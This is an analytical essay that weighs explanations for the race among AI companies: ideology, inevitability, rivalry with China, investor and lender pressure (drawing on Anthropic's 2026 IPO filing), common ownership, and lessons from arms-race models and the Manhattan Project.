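Some critics think the whole project of building AGI comes from a family of ideologies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case for this view in a 2024 article. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these movements share a hope, descended from early twentieth-century eugenics, that technology will create superior minds and a vast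 future in space. They argue that this hope leads companies to pursue one all-purpose AI, which nobody can test properly, instead of well-defined tools for particular jobs.

O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly traces the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists to an online subculture of rationalists, and then to effective altruists, who gave it money and access to governments. Some evidence supports this account of how the race started. For example, Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a 2010 conference organised by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now among the fiercest opponents of superintelligence.

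The critique has a serious problem as an explanation of speed, because many people in these movements want to slow down. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide. "Astronomical Waste," a founding text of longtermism, ranks safety above speed. In his notes, Verdon contrasts e/acc with what he calls the anti-AGI factions of effective altruism. If the same ideas produce both the racers and the people trying to stop them, something else must decide which side a person joins, most likely how dangerous they think AI is.

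In a 2023 reply to an earlier version of the critique, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it lumps very different people together, ignores the left-wing ones and resembles a conspiracy theory. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. The critics can answer the point about slowing down, because Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so they may share the racers' goal. The critique is therefore more convincing about why people want AGI than about why they hurry to build it.

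The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the more practical argument in 2025 that AGI is a myth that attracts investment, gives governments an excuse not to act, and makes the present course look inevitable. It also argued that the technology was shallow, citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That argument is much less convincing now that AI systems help to build their successors. The point about investment can still hold, since an accurate prediction can also attract investment.

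### Inevitability and the race with China

The belief that AI is inevitable usually combines the claim that somebody will eventually build it with the claim that nobody can affect when. The first is quite plausible, but a company needs the second to excuse its speed. Even if AI is certain to arrive, what companies do now may determine whether it arrives in 2028 or 2038, which would allow ten more years of safety research. Amodei seems to accept this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", yet he has since asked for pacing.

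The belief that a worse actor would otherwise win is a version of the "safest hands" motive when that actor is another founder, but the stakes are supposed to be far higher when it is China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the reasoning behind this the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI can do AI research, a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and defences, and can eventually disable every opponent with little harm to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive.

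The case for racing China depends on the winner being able to control its AI. If it can't, coming first gains nothing, and hurrying makes that failure more likely. The case is therefore strongest for people who think control will be fairly easy, and much weaker for a leader who warns that his own models may escape control.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He argues that the story has been promoted largely by people in the West and serves AI companies, which can use it to ask for support and resist regulation. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons also gain from invoking a Chinese victory. Neither argument requires China to be harmless. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh even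 thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

There is also good evidence that Chinese companies are real rivals. Amadori and colleagues cite the chief executive of Alibaba, who said AGI was now his company's primary objective, and Aschenbrenner's view that China could put up a very serious fight. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans in January 2025 with a model close to OpenAI's best public one. It is harder to establish that the Chinese government is racing for the power to disable its enemies, because the companies could be serious competitors even if the government mostly wanted AI for its factories and hospitals.

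Even if the race with China is real, it explains only part of the race between American companies. Wanting the United States to stay ahead of China gives Anthropic no reason to beat Google. If American labs were six months ahead, they could all use some of that time for safety work and still be ahead. A leader who worried mainly about China should therefore welcome a rule that applied to all American companies, as long as it left them ahead of China.

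### How belief in a race can create one

In the two-lab game with a loss of 300, each lab should be Careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be Careful is above 50%. If each puts that chance at 60%, both are Careful and each gets 50. Suppose someone then persuades them that the other lab is probably racing, and each lowers its estimate to 40%. Both now go Fast, and each gets −10. Each also sees the other racing, which seems to confirm the claim, so neither learns that it was false when they first believed it. This can happen only if the danger is in the range where each lab does best by matching its rival.

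Something similar happened in the Cold War. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union went on to build a larger force than the American one. The mistaken belief wasn't the only reason for the build-up, but it helped start it, and the build-up later looked like proof that the race had been real from the start.

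The belief that AGI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, even without any hostility. O'Sullivan describes how investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. All of this makes AGI arrive sooner, provided the technology is feasible.

### Sincere and convenient belief

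People who profit from AI have an obvious reason to believe that building it is good for everyone. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses. If that is right, these beliefs don't explain the race, because companies would move just as fast if their founders believed something else. A founder who became convinced that AI's medical cures were decades away, for example, would keep racing out of worry about China.

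A founder can be insincere without lying. Lindsay borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A founder who repeats whatever impresses investors may never have asked himself whether he believes it.

Sincere beliefs can also be convenient for the industry, because of who ends up running it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that overconfidence and the winner's curse are common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. Suppose a hundred people honestly estimate the chance of disaster, and their estimates average 20% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If only the five least worried start companies, their estimates will average about 10%. The industry is then too optimistic, even though none of the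 founders is lying or fooling himself. Changing one founder's mind might do little, since a less worried person could take his place.

One way to test whether people sincerely hold a belief is to look for actions that the belief would motivate but profit wouldn't. A company racing to cure disease would give medical research a large share of its computing power, even when other customers paid more, and would be glad if a rival found the cure. A company that feared China would pay for strong security against theft of its models before anyone required it. And it would be odd for someone who thought AI was inevitable to lobby against a law on the grounds that it would stop AI.

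Caution that puts a company at a disadvantage is also evidence, though of belief in the danger. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and it has decided to publish a commercially sensitive measure of its progress, according to NDTV Profit. Both count in its favour, but the claim of competitive harm is the company's own. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, but that statement requires no sacrifice until the company has to choose between the two.

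People's motives for hurrying are clearest when their original reason disappears. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't, and Joseph Rotblat left, the only scientist known to have resigned from the project on grounds of conscience. The others may have been sincere about Germany when they joined, but by late 1944 they had other reasons to finish the bomb.

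## The demands of investors and lenders

A company can't leave the AI race as easily as Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once his reason for joining it had gone. It has shareholders who paid for growth, employees whose savings are in its shares, and contracts to rent computers. According to those who attribute the race to financial pressure, these obligations keep the company racing.

### From a share price to a need for speed

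Training a frontier model costs a great deal before it earns anything, so AI companies sell shares to investors who expect them to become much bigger. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts its revenue over the year to September at $35 billion, so the valuation was about 43 times revenue. If those investors want a return of 10% a year for ten years, the company has to be worth about $3.9 trillion by 2036. If it were then valued at 25 times annual profit, it would need to make a profit of about $156 billion a year.

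Shareholders can't sue a company merely for growing more slowly than they hoped. The pressure comes when it needs more money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will be worth $3 trillion if it leads the industry and $500 billion if it doesn't. With a 40% chance of leading, it is worth $1.5 trillion. If it slows down alone and its chance falls to 30%, it loses $250 billion of value. (If every company slowed equally, its chance would stay at 40%, so investors have less to fear from a common rule.)

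A lower share price alone does the company little harm. To raise $100 billion, it would have to give new investors 7.4% of its shares instead of 6.3%. The greater danger is that investors refuse to put in any money, or that the falling price drives employees away.

Employees are also investors, because AI companies pay them partly in shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* described an offer in May 2025 to buy back up to a fifth of each long-serving employee's shares, capped at $2 million per person. Anthropic's valuation was then $61.5 billion, and it has since risen more than twentyfold. Employees whose shares have gained that much have a strong interest in the next rise, and those who joined late can lose a lot if the price falls.

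Companies also compete for the same investors. When Anthropic began the process of going public in June, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts thought listing first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI listings at once. A company that looks slow may therefore find that investors have already put their money into its rival.

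Contracts for computing power commit an AI company to payments based on growth it only hopes for. Suppliers build data centres years ahead and want a guarantee that somebody will pay for them, so the company owes the money even if its customers don't arrive.

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to want a company to take risks. Suppose a company owes 100 and has two plans. The safe one will bring in 110, while the risky one has an even chance of bringing in 200 or nothing. Lenders prefer the safe plan, which repays them in full. Shareholders get only 10 from the safe plan but an average of 50 from the risky one, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. A large debt can therefore give shareholders a reason to favor gambling on winning a race, even though lenders don't want the company to do so.

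### What investors asked of OpenAI

OpenAI is the best-documented case of investors getting a company to change. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the control of its nonprofit. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return as much as $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. OpenAI still warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

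When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI that July, putting in $1 billion, it also became the company's exclusive cloud provider. It made a much larger investment in 2023, and press reports said it would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had its money back, then 49% up to a limit. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits.

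By then OpenAI wanted to remove the cap. Investors in its October 2024 funding round could reportedly ask for their money back if the company didn't convert within two years. That December, OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of $40 billion, but said the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

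OpenAI gave up a plan to end its nonprofit's control and, in October 2025, restructured as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft had about 27%. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

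SoftBank had made up to $20 billion of its investment conditional on the change. It was demanding a different kind of share, though, and the published terms did not require OpenAI to release models faster. Removing the cap may still encourage speed, since investors now benefit fully from the most extreme successes, which are the ones people race for. Competition was also a reason for removing it. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

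OpenAI now depends on new money much more than Anthropic does. It has increased its projected spending on computing to around $750 billion through 2030, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. That would average $150 billion a year over five years, nearly four times its annual revenue if the third quarter of 2026 is typical. Pejic argues that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", because listing at a lower valuation than its last would raise comparatively little cash and damage its story about the future. A company in that position would find it hard to announce a slowdown.

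### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In September 2026, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Its report, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, put the planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. This included about $161 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom, $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic must pay these amounts almost whatever happens. For example, if it uses less of Google's computing than it promised, it has to pay the difference. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel at 90 days' notice, and over $20 billion for the chip maker AMD.

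In the public filing of 26 October, Google's minimum had risen to $114.5 billion, Microsoft's to $44.9 billion and the maximum for Musk's company, now SpaceXAI, to $120.5 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The article also cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for all the agreements, some of which are conditional. AI Central (2026) attributes the $518 billion total to the October filing, but that is probably the September total.

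How alarming these sums are depends on which period's revenue we compare them with. Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The table spreads each total evenly over ten years and divides the yearly amount by a year's revenue.

| Anthropic's revenue | $414 billion it can't easily cancel | $518 billion in the draft | $807 billion at most |
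|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: $4.6 billion | 9.0 times | 11.3 times | 17.6 times |
| Year to September 2026: $35 billion | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four: $67 billion | 0.6 times | 0.8 times | 1.2 times |

Anthropic signed many of these contracts when its revenue was a small fraction of what it is now, so it was betting heavily on growth. In the first half of 2026, it spent 55% of its revenue on computing and came close to breaking even. To keep that share at 55%, it would need $94 billion in annual revenue to pay for the commitments in the draft, or $147 billion to pay for the maximum. The $94 billion is 40% more than its current annual rate, which grew by 45% in the third quarter, a quarter thezvi called disappointing.

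If Anthropic stopped improving its models and lost half its revenue, it would take in about $34 billion a year. It would owe about $41 billion a year under the contracts in the draft that it can't easily cancel, and its other costs ran at about $16 billion a year in early 2026, so it would fall short by about $24 billion a year. The $132 billion it had in cash and short-term investments in June would cover that for more than five years. On the largest estimate of its commitments, with SpaceXAI's contract cancelled, the money would last about two and a half years. These estimates leave out the $107 billion it raised in November.

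This estimate is rough, because the payments won't be even and revenue could fall by more than half. But bills alone don't explain why Anthropic couldn't pause for six months, and they are a much better explanation of why it couldn't stop for good.

A long slowdown could also upset lenders. Banks including Morgan Stanley and Citi have organised a $63 billion vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to AI Central. The vehicle's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade, thezvi reports. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and make it more likely to default, since most of its customers pay by usage while its infrastructure costs are fixed.

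### Safety as a cost in the prospectus

According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told prospective investors in its September draft that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases to stay competitive, because new models bring in usage and revenue. It also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers. Anthropic didn't disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety, but in a separate post that month it reported that safety had received 6% of its research computing during a sample week in July.

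In its October filing, Anthropic also says that delays in training can postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Enforcing its own rules costs the company money too. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its policies or commercial terms, which would be around $2 billion. It keeps earning revenue from such customers while it investigates them.

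Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic will do. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, as saying that long lists of risks are common. The remark about the pace of releases is more informative, because a safety-minded company gains nothing by exaggerating its need to hurry. thezvi also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't limit its pace of development unilaterally, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Both statements give competition as the reason for speed, without mentioning impatient shareholders.

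There is some evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and has chosen not to make image or video generators. The second example is weaker evidence because a filing explains that skipping these products leaves more computing power for research as well as safety, and research makes the models stronger.

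### Money without votes

Founders sought this money, and some of them took care to get it without giving up control, so capital may be a tool of their ambition. Anthropic's shares come in five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
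| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders' ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the votes each, according to Financial Express, so together they have about 61%. They decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The arrangement starts to wind down only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but the directors it elects could. The company's largest suppliers have invested billions in it but have almost no vote.

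Investors accepted such terms because they were desperate to invest. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion and ended up with $13 billion. A company with so many willing investors can turn away those who want to give orders. The money also helps Anthropic grow, and *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (Big Technology, 2025) reported that Amodei hoped the company's size would help him influence the industry's direction. That fits the wish to put AI in the safest hands. If that is his motive, he and the investors serve each other's purposes.

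Founder control doesn't remove all financial pressure, because the founders still need people to buy new shares, even if they can ignore angry shareholders. They also own about a fifth of the Class A stock between them, so they profit from growth. They have pledged 80% of their holdings to charity, which weakens wealth as a motive but doesn't affect the appeal of fame or power.

OpenAI had less freedom in 2025 because it needed SoftBank's money and had promised to restructure in order to receive the full amount. Altman took no shares in the new company, and the nonprofit appoints its board, so he has far less voting power than Anthropic's founders. If investors are pushing any frontier company to hurry, it is more likely to be OpenAI than Anthropic.

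### Investors who own several rivals

An investor who owns shares in several competitors should want them to compete less. If OpenAI takes a customer from Anthropic by spending more on research, someone who owns equal parts of both has paid for the research and gained nothing. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this idea on airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They compared routes on which the competing airlines had more or fewer large shareholders in common, and studied the 2009 merger of the fund managers BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to ticket prices. They estimated that common ownership had raised ticket prices by 3 to 7% on the average route.

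Critics dispute the result. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) found that the correlation with prices came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned or controlled the airlines. It is also unclear how a fund that owns 5% of an airline would get it to raise fares. Miguel Antón and colleagues (2023) suggest that the fund doesn't need to give any instructions, because firms with more common owners tie their executives' pay less closely to performance, so the executives don't compete as hard. The evidence is probably too uncertain to support predictions about AI companies, but we can still work out what common owners should want.

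Suppose such an investor controls a company and makes it maximise its own profit plus λ times its rival's, where λ is the investor's stake in the rival divided by its stake in the company. In the two-lab game with a loss of 100, a lab would keep to a truce if λ were above one-third, and would hold back even against a racing rival if λ were above about 0.7. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. At the reported valuation of $350 billion, the full amount would have bought about 1.4% of the company. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so its λ there would be only 0.05, far too low to stop OpenAI from racing.

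The same two stakes would have the opposite effect at Anthropic. A dollar of OpenAI's profit would be worth as much to Microsoft as $19 of Anthropic's, so Microsoft would gladly see Anthropic slow down and lose. According to the September draft, the interests of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, "may not be fully aligned" with its own. This possible conflict is a good reason to give business partners nonvoting shares, but doing so also denies a vote to investors who might prefer a slower race.

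Suppliers that own shares in AI labs have another reason to favor racing. A chip maker might own 10% of each lab and keep 50 cents of every dollar the labs spend on its chips. If a lab then spends an extra dollar on chips just to keep level with its rivals, the chip maker loses 10 cents as a shareholder but gains 50 cents as a seller. It would lose from the extra spending only if its stake were larger than its profit margin. AMD, for example, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and expects to supply it with computing worth more than $20 billion. Musk's SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic but expects to receive about $3.1 billion a month from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

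Index funds, which buy a bit of every large company, come closest to the common owner in the theory. They hold similar fractions of many rivals and would lose on everything else they own if AI caused a disaster. In Gan's model, a single owner with equal shares of all the labs and the power to command them would choose the much slower pace of the common rule. But index funds have no say over OpenAI while it stays private, and the founders of Anthropic and Meta can outvote them.

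OpenAI has even discouraged common ownership, trying to choose investors who would want it to win. In October 2024, the press reported that it had asked investors not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later described a narrower policy, under which investors would lose access to confidential information if they made an active investment in a competitor.

### Demanding speed and making it possible

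An investor demands speed if it would withhold money from a company that slowed down, or offer the company worse terms. An investor only makes speed possible if the company would move just as fast with the same amount from a donor who asked for nothing in return. The race would slow in both cases if the money ran out, so we couldn't tell from a funding crisis which kind of investor had been funding it.

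None of the known investment terms sets a date for a more capable model. SoftBank wanted OpenAI to restructure. Google and Amazon want to be paid for the use of their computers, and when Amazon announced a further investment in Anthropic in April 2026, up to $20 billion of it depended on commercial milestones. Such terms push companies to bring in revenue, which requires speed only as long as customers switch to whoever has the best model. Much of the pressure from investors and lenders to move fast therefore depends on competition between the companies, and a rule that applied to all of them would relieve it.

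Investors' impatience is a separate matter, since a rule that applied to all the labs wouldn't change it. Without any contest, the labs in Gan's model would move as fast as they do only if they discounted the future at 33% a year. Anthropic's junior debt yields about 8.5%, according to thezvi. At that rate, discounting and the hazard externality together would account for about a quarter of the labs' unwillingness to wait another month. Shareholders bear more risk than lenders and want higher returns, but even at 15% a year, discounting and the externality would account for less than half. Ordinary financial impatience could therefore explain a good part of the speed in the model, but not all of it.

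Some investors may be careless rather than impatient or demanding. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks* that the industry was in a bubble with both smart and "dumb money", and that some investors and companies were taking on a lot of debt. People who invest because everybody else is investing don't need to ask for speed to encourage it, because their money helps founders who already wanted to go fast to do so.

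Google is the hardest case to explain by pressure from investors and lenders. For years it paid for its AI models out of advertising profits, without needing to impress lenders or a next round of investors, and it raced anyway. By June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but it was already in the race before it sought that money.

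## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

Since pressure from investors and lenders can't explain why Google joined the race, three explanations are left. Google may have been keeping up with OpenAI, Demis Hassabis may have wanted to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else, or he may have thought the cures it could lead to were worth hurrying for. Any of these would make a company train bigger models as fast as it could, so seeing Google do that doesn't tell us which is right.

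Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. All four explanations predict that AI companies will race, spend enormous sums, release products frequently and have leaders who talk a lot about their competitors. To tell the explanations apart, we need events for which their predictions differ.

### Three pushes that start the same race

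In the two-lab game with a loss of 300, each lab does best by matching the other, so two Careful labs can stay Careful as long as they trust each other. Suppose that ambition, belief or financial pressure then pushes lab A towards speed. Here, ambition means that its founder comes to value winning at 100 more than the prize is worth, belief means that he decides the lab would lose only 100 in a disaster, and financial pressure means that its investors start to penalise it by 30 whenever it is Careful.

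| What lab A gets | Both Careful | A Fast, B Careful | A Careful, B Fast | Both Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 50 | 35 | −25 | −10 |
| Private benefit of 100 for winning | 100 | 115 | −5 | 40 |
| Perceived loss of only 100 | 50 | 65 | 5 | 30 |
| Funding penalty of 30 for being Careful | 20 | 35 | −55 | −10 |

Whichever push lab A received, it now gets 15 more from Fast than from Careful while lab B is Careful, so it goes Fast. Nobody has pushed lab B, but it would get −25 by staying Careful and −10 by going Fast, so it follows. In all three cases, an outsider would see one lab speed up and the other follow.

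If the push ends because the founder loses interest in glory or changes his mind about the danger, or because the investors drop their penalty, lab A's payoffs return to those in the top row. But lab B is already Fast, so lab A would get −25 by slowing down alone and −10 by staying Fast, and so both labs stay Fast.

Both leaders could now truthfully say that they are racing only because the other is, and that they would welcome a truce. Anyone who interviewed them would conclude that the race was structural. Structure does explain why the race continues, but not why it began, because without the push to lab A both labs would still be Careful.

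We would have to see what lab A does when it no longer needs to keep up to find out whether a push is still there. Suppose a court orders lab B to be Careful. If the push has gone, lab A slows down too, because it gets 50 from being Careful and 35 from staying Fast. If its founder still wants the extra 100, lab A stays Fast, because that gives 115 and being Careful gives 100.

To find out which push is at work, we need to make a second change while lab B is still Careful. Dropping the funding penalty slows lab A only if the penalty was the push. Convincing its leader that the lab would lose 300 in a disaster, not 100, slows it only if his low estimate was the push. A new founder might not care about glory, but he might also see the danger differently, so a slowdown after he arrives would fit both ambition and belief. While lab B is Fast, none of these changes would have a visible effect.

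Evidence of danger also has to be strong enough to slow some labs but not all of them. Against a Careful rival, an ambitious or financially pressed lab stays Fast until its expected loss passes 400, while a lab with no such push slows down once its expected loss passes 200. If news raised every lab's estimate to 350, only the lab that had underestimated the danger would slow down. All three would slow down at an estimate of 500, so we would learn nothing about their motives.

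### The same problem in arms races

Researchers who study military arms races have struggled with this for about a century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his work on the weather, began describing the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the pair of equations that made him famous in this field. Each country's equation has the same form:

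change in own effort = k × rival's effort − a × own effort + g

Here k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how much the burden of its own arms restrains further arming. The last term, g, is an inner drive that makes a country arm even if its rival has no arms. Richardson described g as "grievances and ambitions, provisionally regarded as constant", according to Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016). For an AI company, k would represent competition, while g would combine the founder's ambition and convictions with the investors' demands.

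If two identical sides have a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 1, their effort stops changing when 0.5x − x + 1 = 0, so each settles at x = 2. Each would settle at 1 if it didn't react to the other (k = 0), and at 0 if it had no inner drive (g = 0).

The share of the race that is due to reaction depends on which cause we remove first. If we remove reaction first, effort falls from 2 to 1, and reaction seems to explain half. If we remove the inner drive first, effort falls to 0, which leaves nothing for reaction to explain. Reaction multiplies whatever drive there is, so it has no separate share that we could measure. Gan's division of the AI race into its causes depends on the order of removal for the same reason.

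The explanations are harder to tell apart if only one side has an inner drive. With g = 1 for side A and g = 0 for side B, side A settles at about 1.33 and side B at about 0.67. Side B only reacts to side A, and would do nothing if side A weren't driven. But a researcher who studied only side B would find a perfect example of the structural account.

Once the inner drive behind a race has gone, effort fades if fatigue (a) is stronger than reaction (k), but keeps growing if reaction is stronger and somebody has already started. Smith mentions that three countries can be unstable together even though every pair of them would be stable, and the example above shows how. With a third identical side, each one reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1, which cancels its fatigue, so the inner drive pushes effort up for ever. A study of OpenAI and Anthropic that ignored other companies could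 be badly wrong about where the race was heading.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending had grown exponentially, as the model allows, and he took this as support for it. But as Smith points out, spending can also grow exponentially without either side reacting to the other, because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both are reacting to a third country. Economists call this an identification problem. Different causes can produce the same data, so more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

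Later researchers had to decide whether to count money or warheads, which exchange rate to use and how long a country takes to react. The fatigue term could also measure exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards the forces it wants. Smith warns that with so many choices, a researcher can keep searching until some version confirms what he already believed. Most surveys find only limited evidence of stable reactions. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 did seem to follow such a pattern, but it apparently broke down at about the time both went nuclear. There are far fewer than 35 years of data on frontier AI companies, and their technology has changed more.

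Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The leaders of AI companies do stop to think, and some have probably read the models, so a fixed k is unlikely. But people who think ahead can also announce how they will react, which provides another kind of evidence. Before the First World War, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Under that policy, it would have needed fewer ships if those navies had shrunk. If it had kept building at the same rate anyway, its claim to be merely keeping up would have looked doubtful. Outsiders could check an AI company's conduct in a similar way if it published its own rule for matching its rivals.

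Political scientists have also tried to sort the causes of arms build-ups. Between them, *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (Buzan and Herring, 1998) and the earlier Buzan book it reworked cover three models. In the action-reaction model, countries arm because their rivals do. In the domestic structure model, the pressure comes from inside the country, for example from manufacturers who want orders. In the technological imperative model, better weapons keep becoming possible, so a country has to modernise even if no particular enemy threatens it.

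Action and reaction is roughly the structural account, while founders, convictions and investors would all fall under domestic structure. The technological imperative isn't one of the four accounts, but any test has to allow for it because, if Amodei is right, better tools explain much of the recent acceleration. If a better coding tool speeds up every company in the same month, their releases will bunch together as though the companies were reacting to one another. Buzan and Herring tried to avoid the earlier book's technological determinism, and the same caution is sensible here, since a company can still decide how hard to use its tools.

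### The atomic bomb after the German threat

The Manhattan Project comes close to the experiment in which a court orders lab B to be Careful. If the project had been only a reaction to Germany, it should have slowed or stopped when the German threat faded and Joseph Rotblat left. Instead, it continued and tested a bomb in July 1945.

*Rotblat Account* describes the reasons other scientists gave for staying. Most often, they were simply curious whether their calculations would prove correct, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

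The scientists had worked side by side, and when they lost one shared reason for the work, it became clear that they had others. The same might happen at an AI company if its main rival dropped out. A researcher who had worried only about that rival would relax, while one who wanted to see whether the next model would work would carry on. Curiosity doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations, but it is probably closest to ambition, because a curious scientist gets something from doing the work himself that he wouldn't get from reading about a rival's success.

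But the project may still have had a rival after Germany dropped out. Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Groves meant it, he already had another rival in mind, and rivalry between states could still have been driving the project. Germany's withdrawal would then show only that the project no longer depended on the race with Germany. To test the structural account properly, we would need to see what a company does when *every* rival it worries about slows down.

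The company also has to know that its rival has dropped out. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he doubted from early on whether the Germans could build an atomic bomb, but stayed on the Manhattan Project because he couldn't be sure they wouldn't find a shortcut. The Germans had given up long before he learned of it, so for a good part of the project some of its scientists were racing against a competitor that had already quit.

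Rotblat published his recollections in 1985, about forty years after the events, and he vouched for Groves's meaning but not his exact words. His resignation is excellent evidence of why he had been building a bomb, but much weaker evidence of why the United States was building one, because the project didn't depend on him. Similarly, when a researcher resigns from an AI company in protest, the resignation reveals more about the researcher's motives than about the company's.

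### What each account predicts

The predictions in the table assume that a single cause explains nearly all of a company's behaviour. In real companies the causes will be mixed, so the table is useful for judging which column a company's behaviour most resembles.

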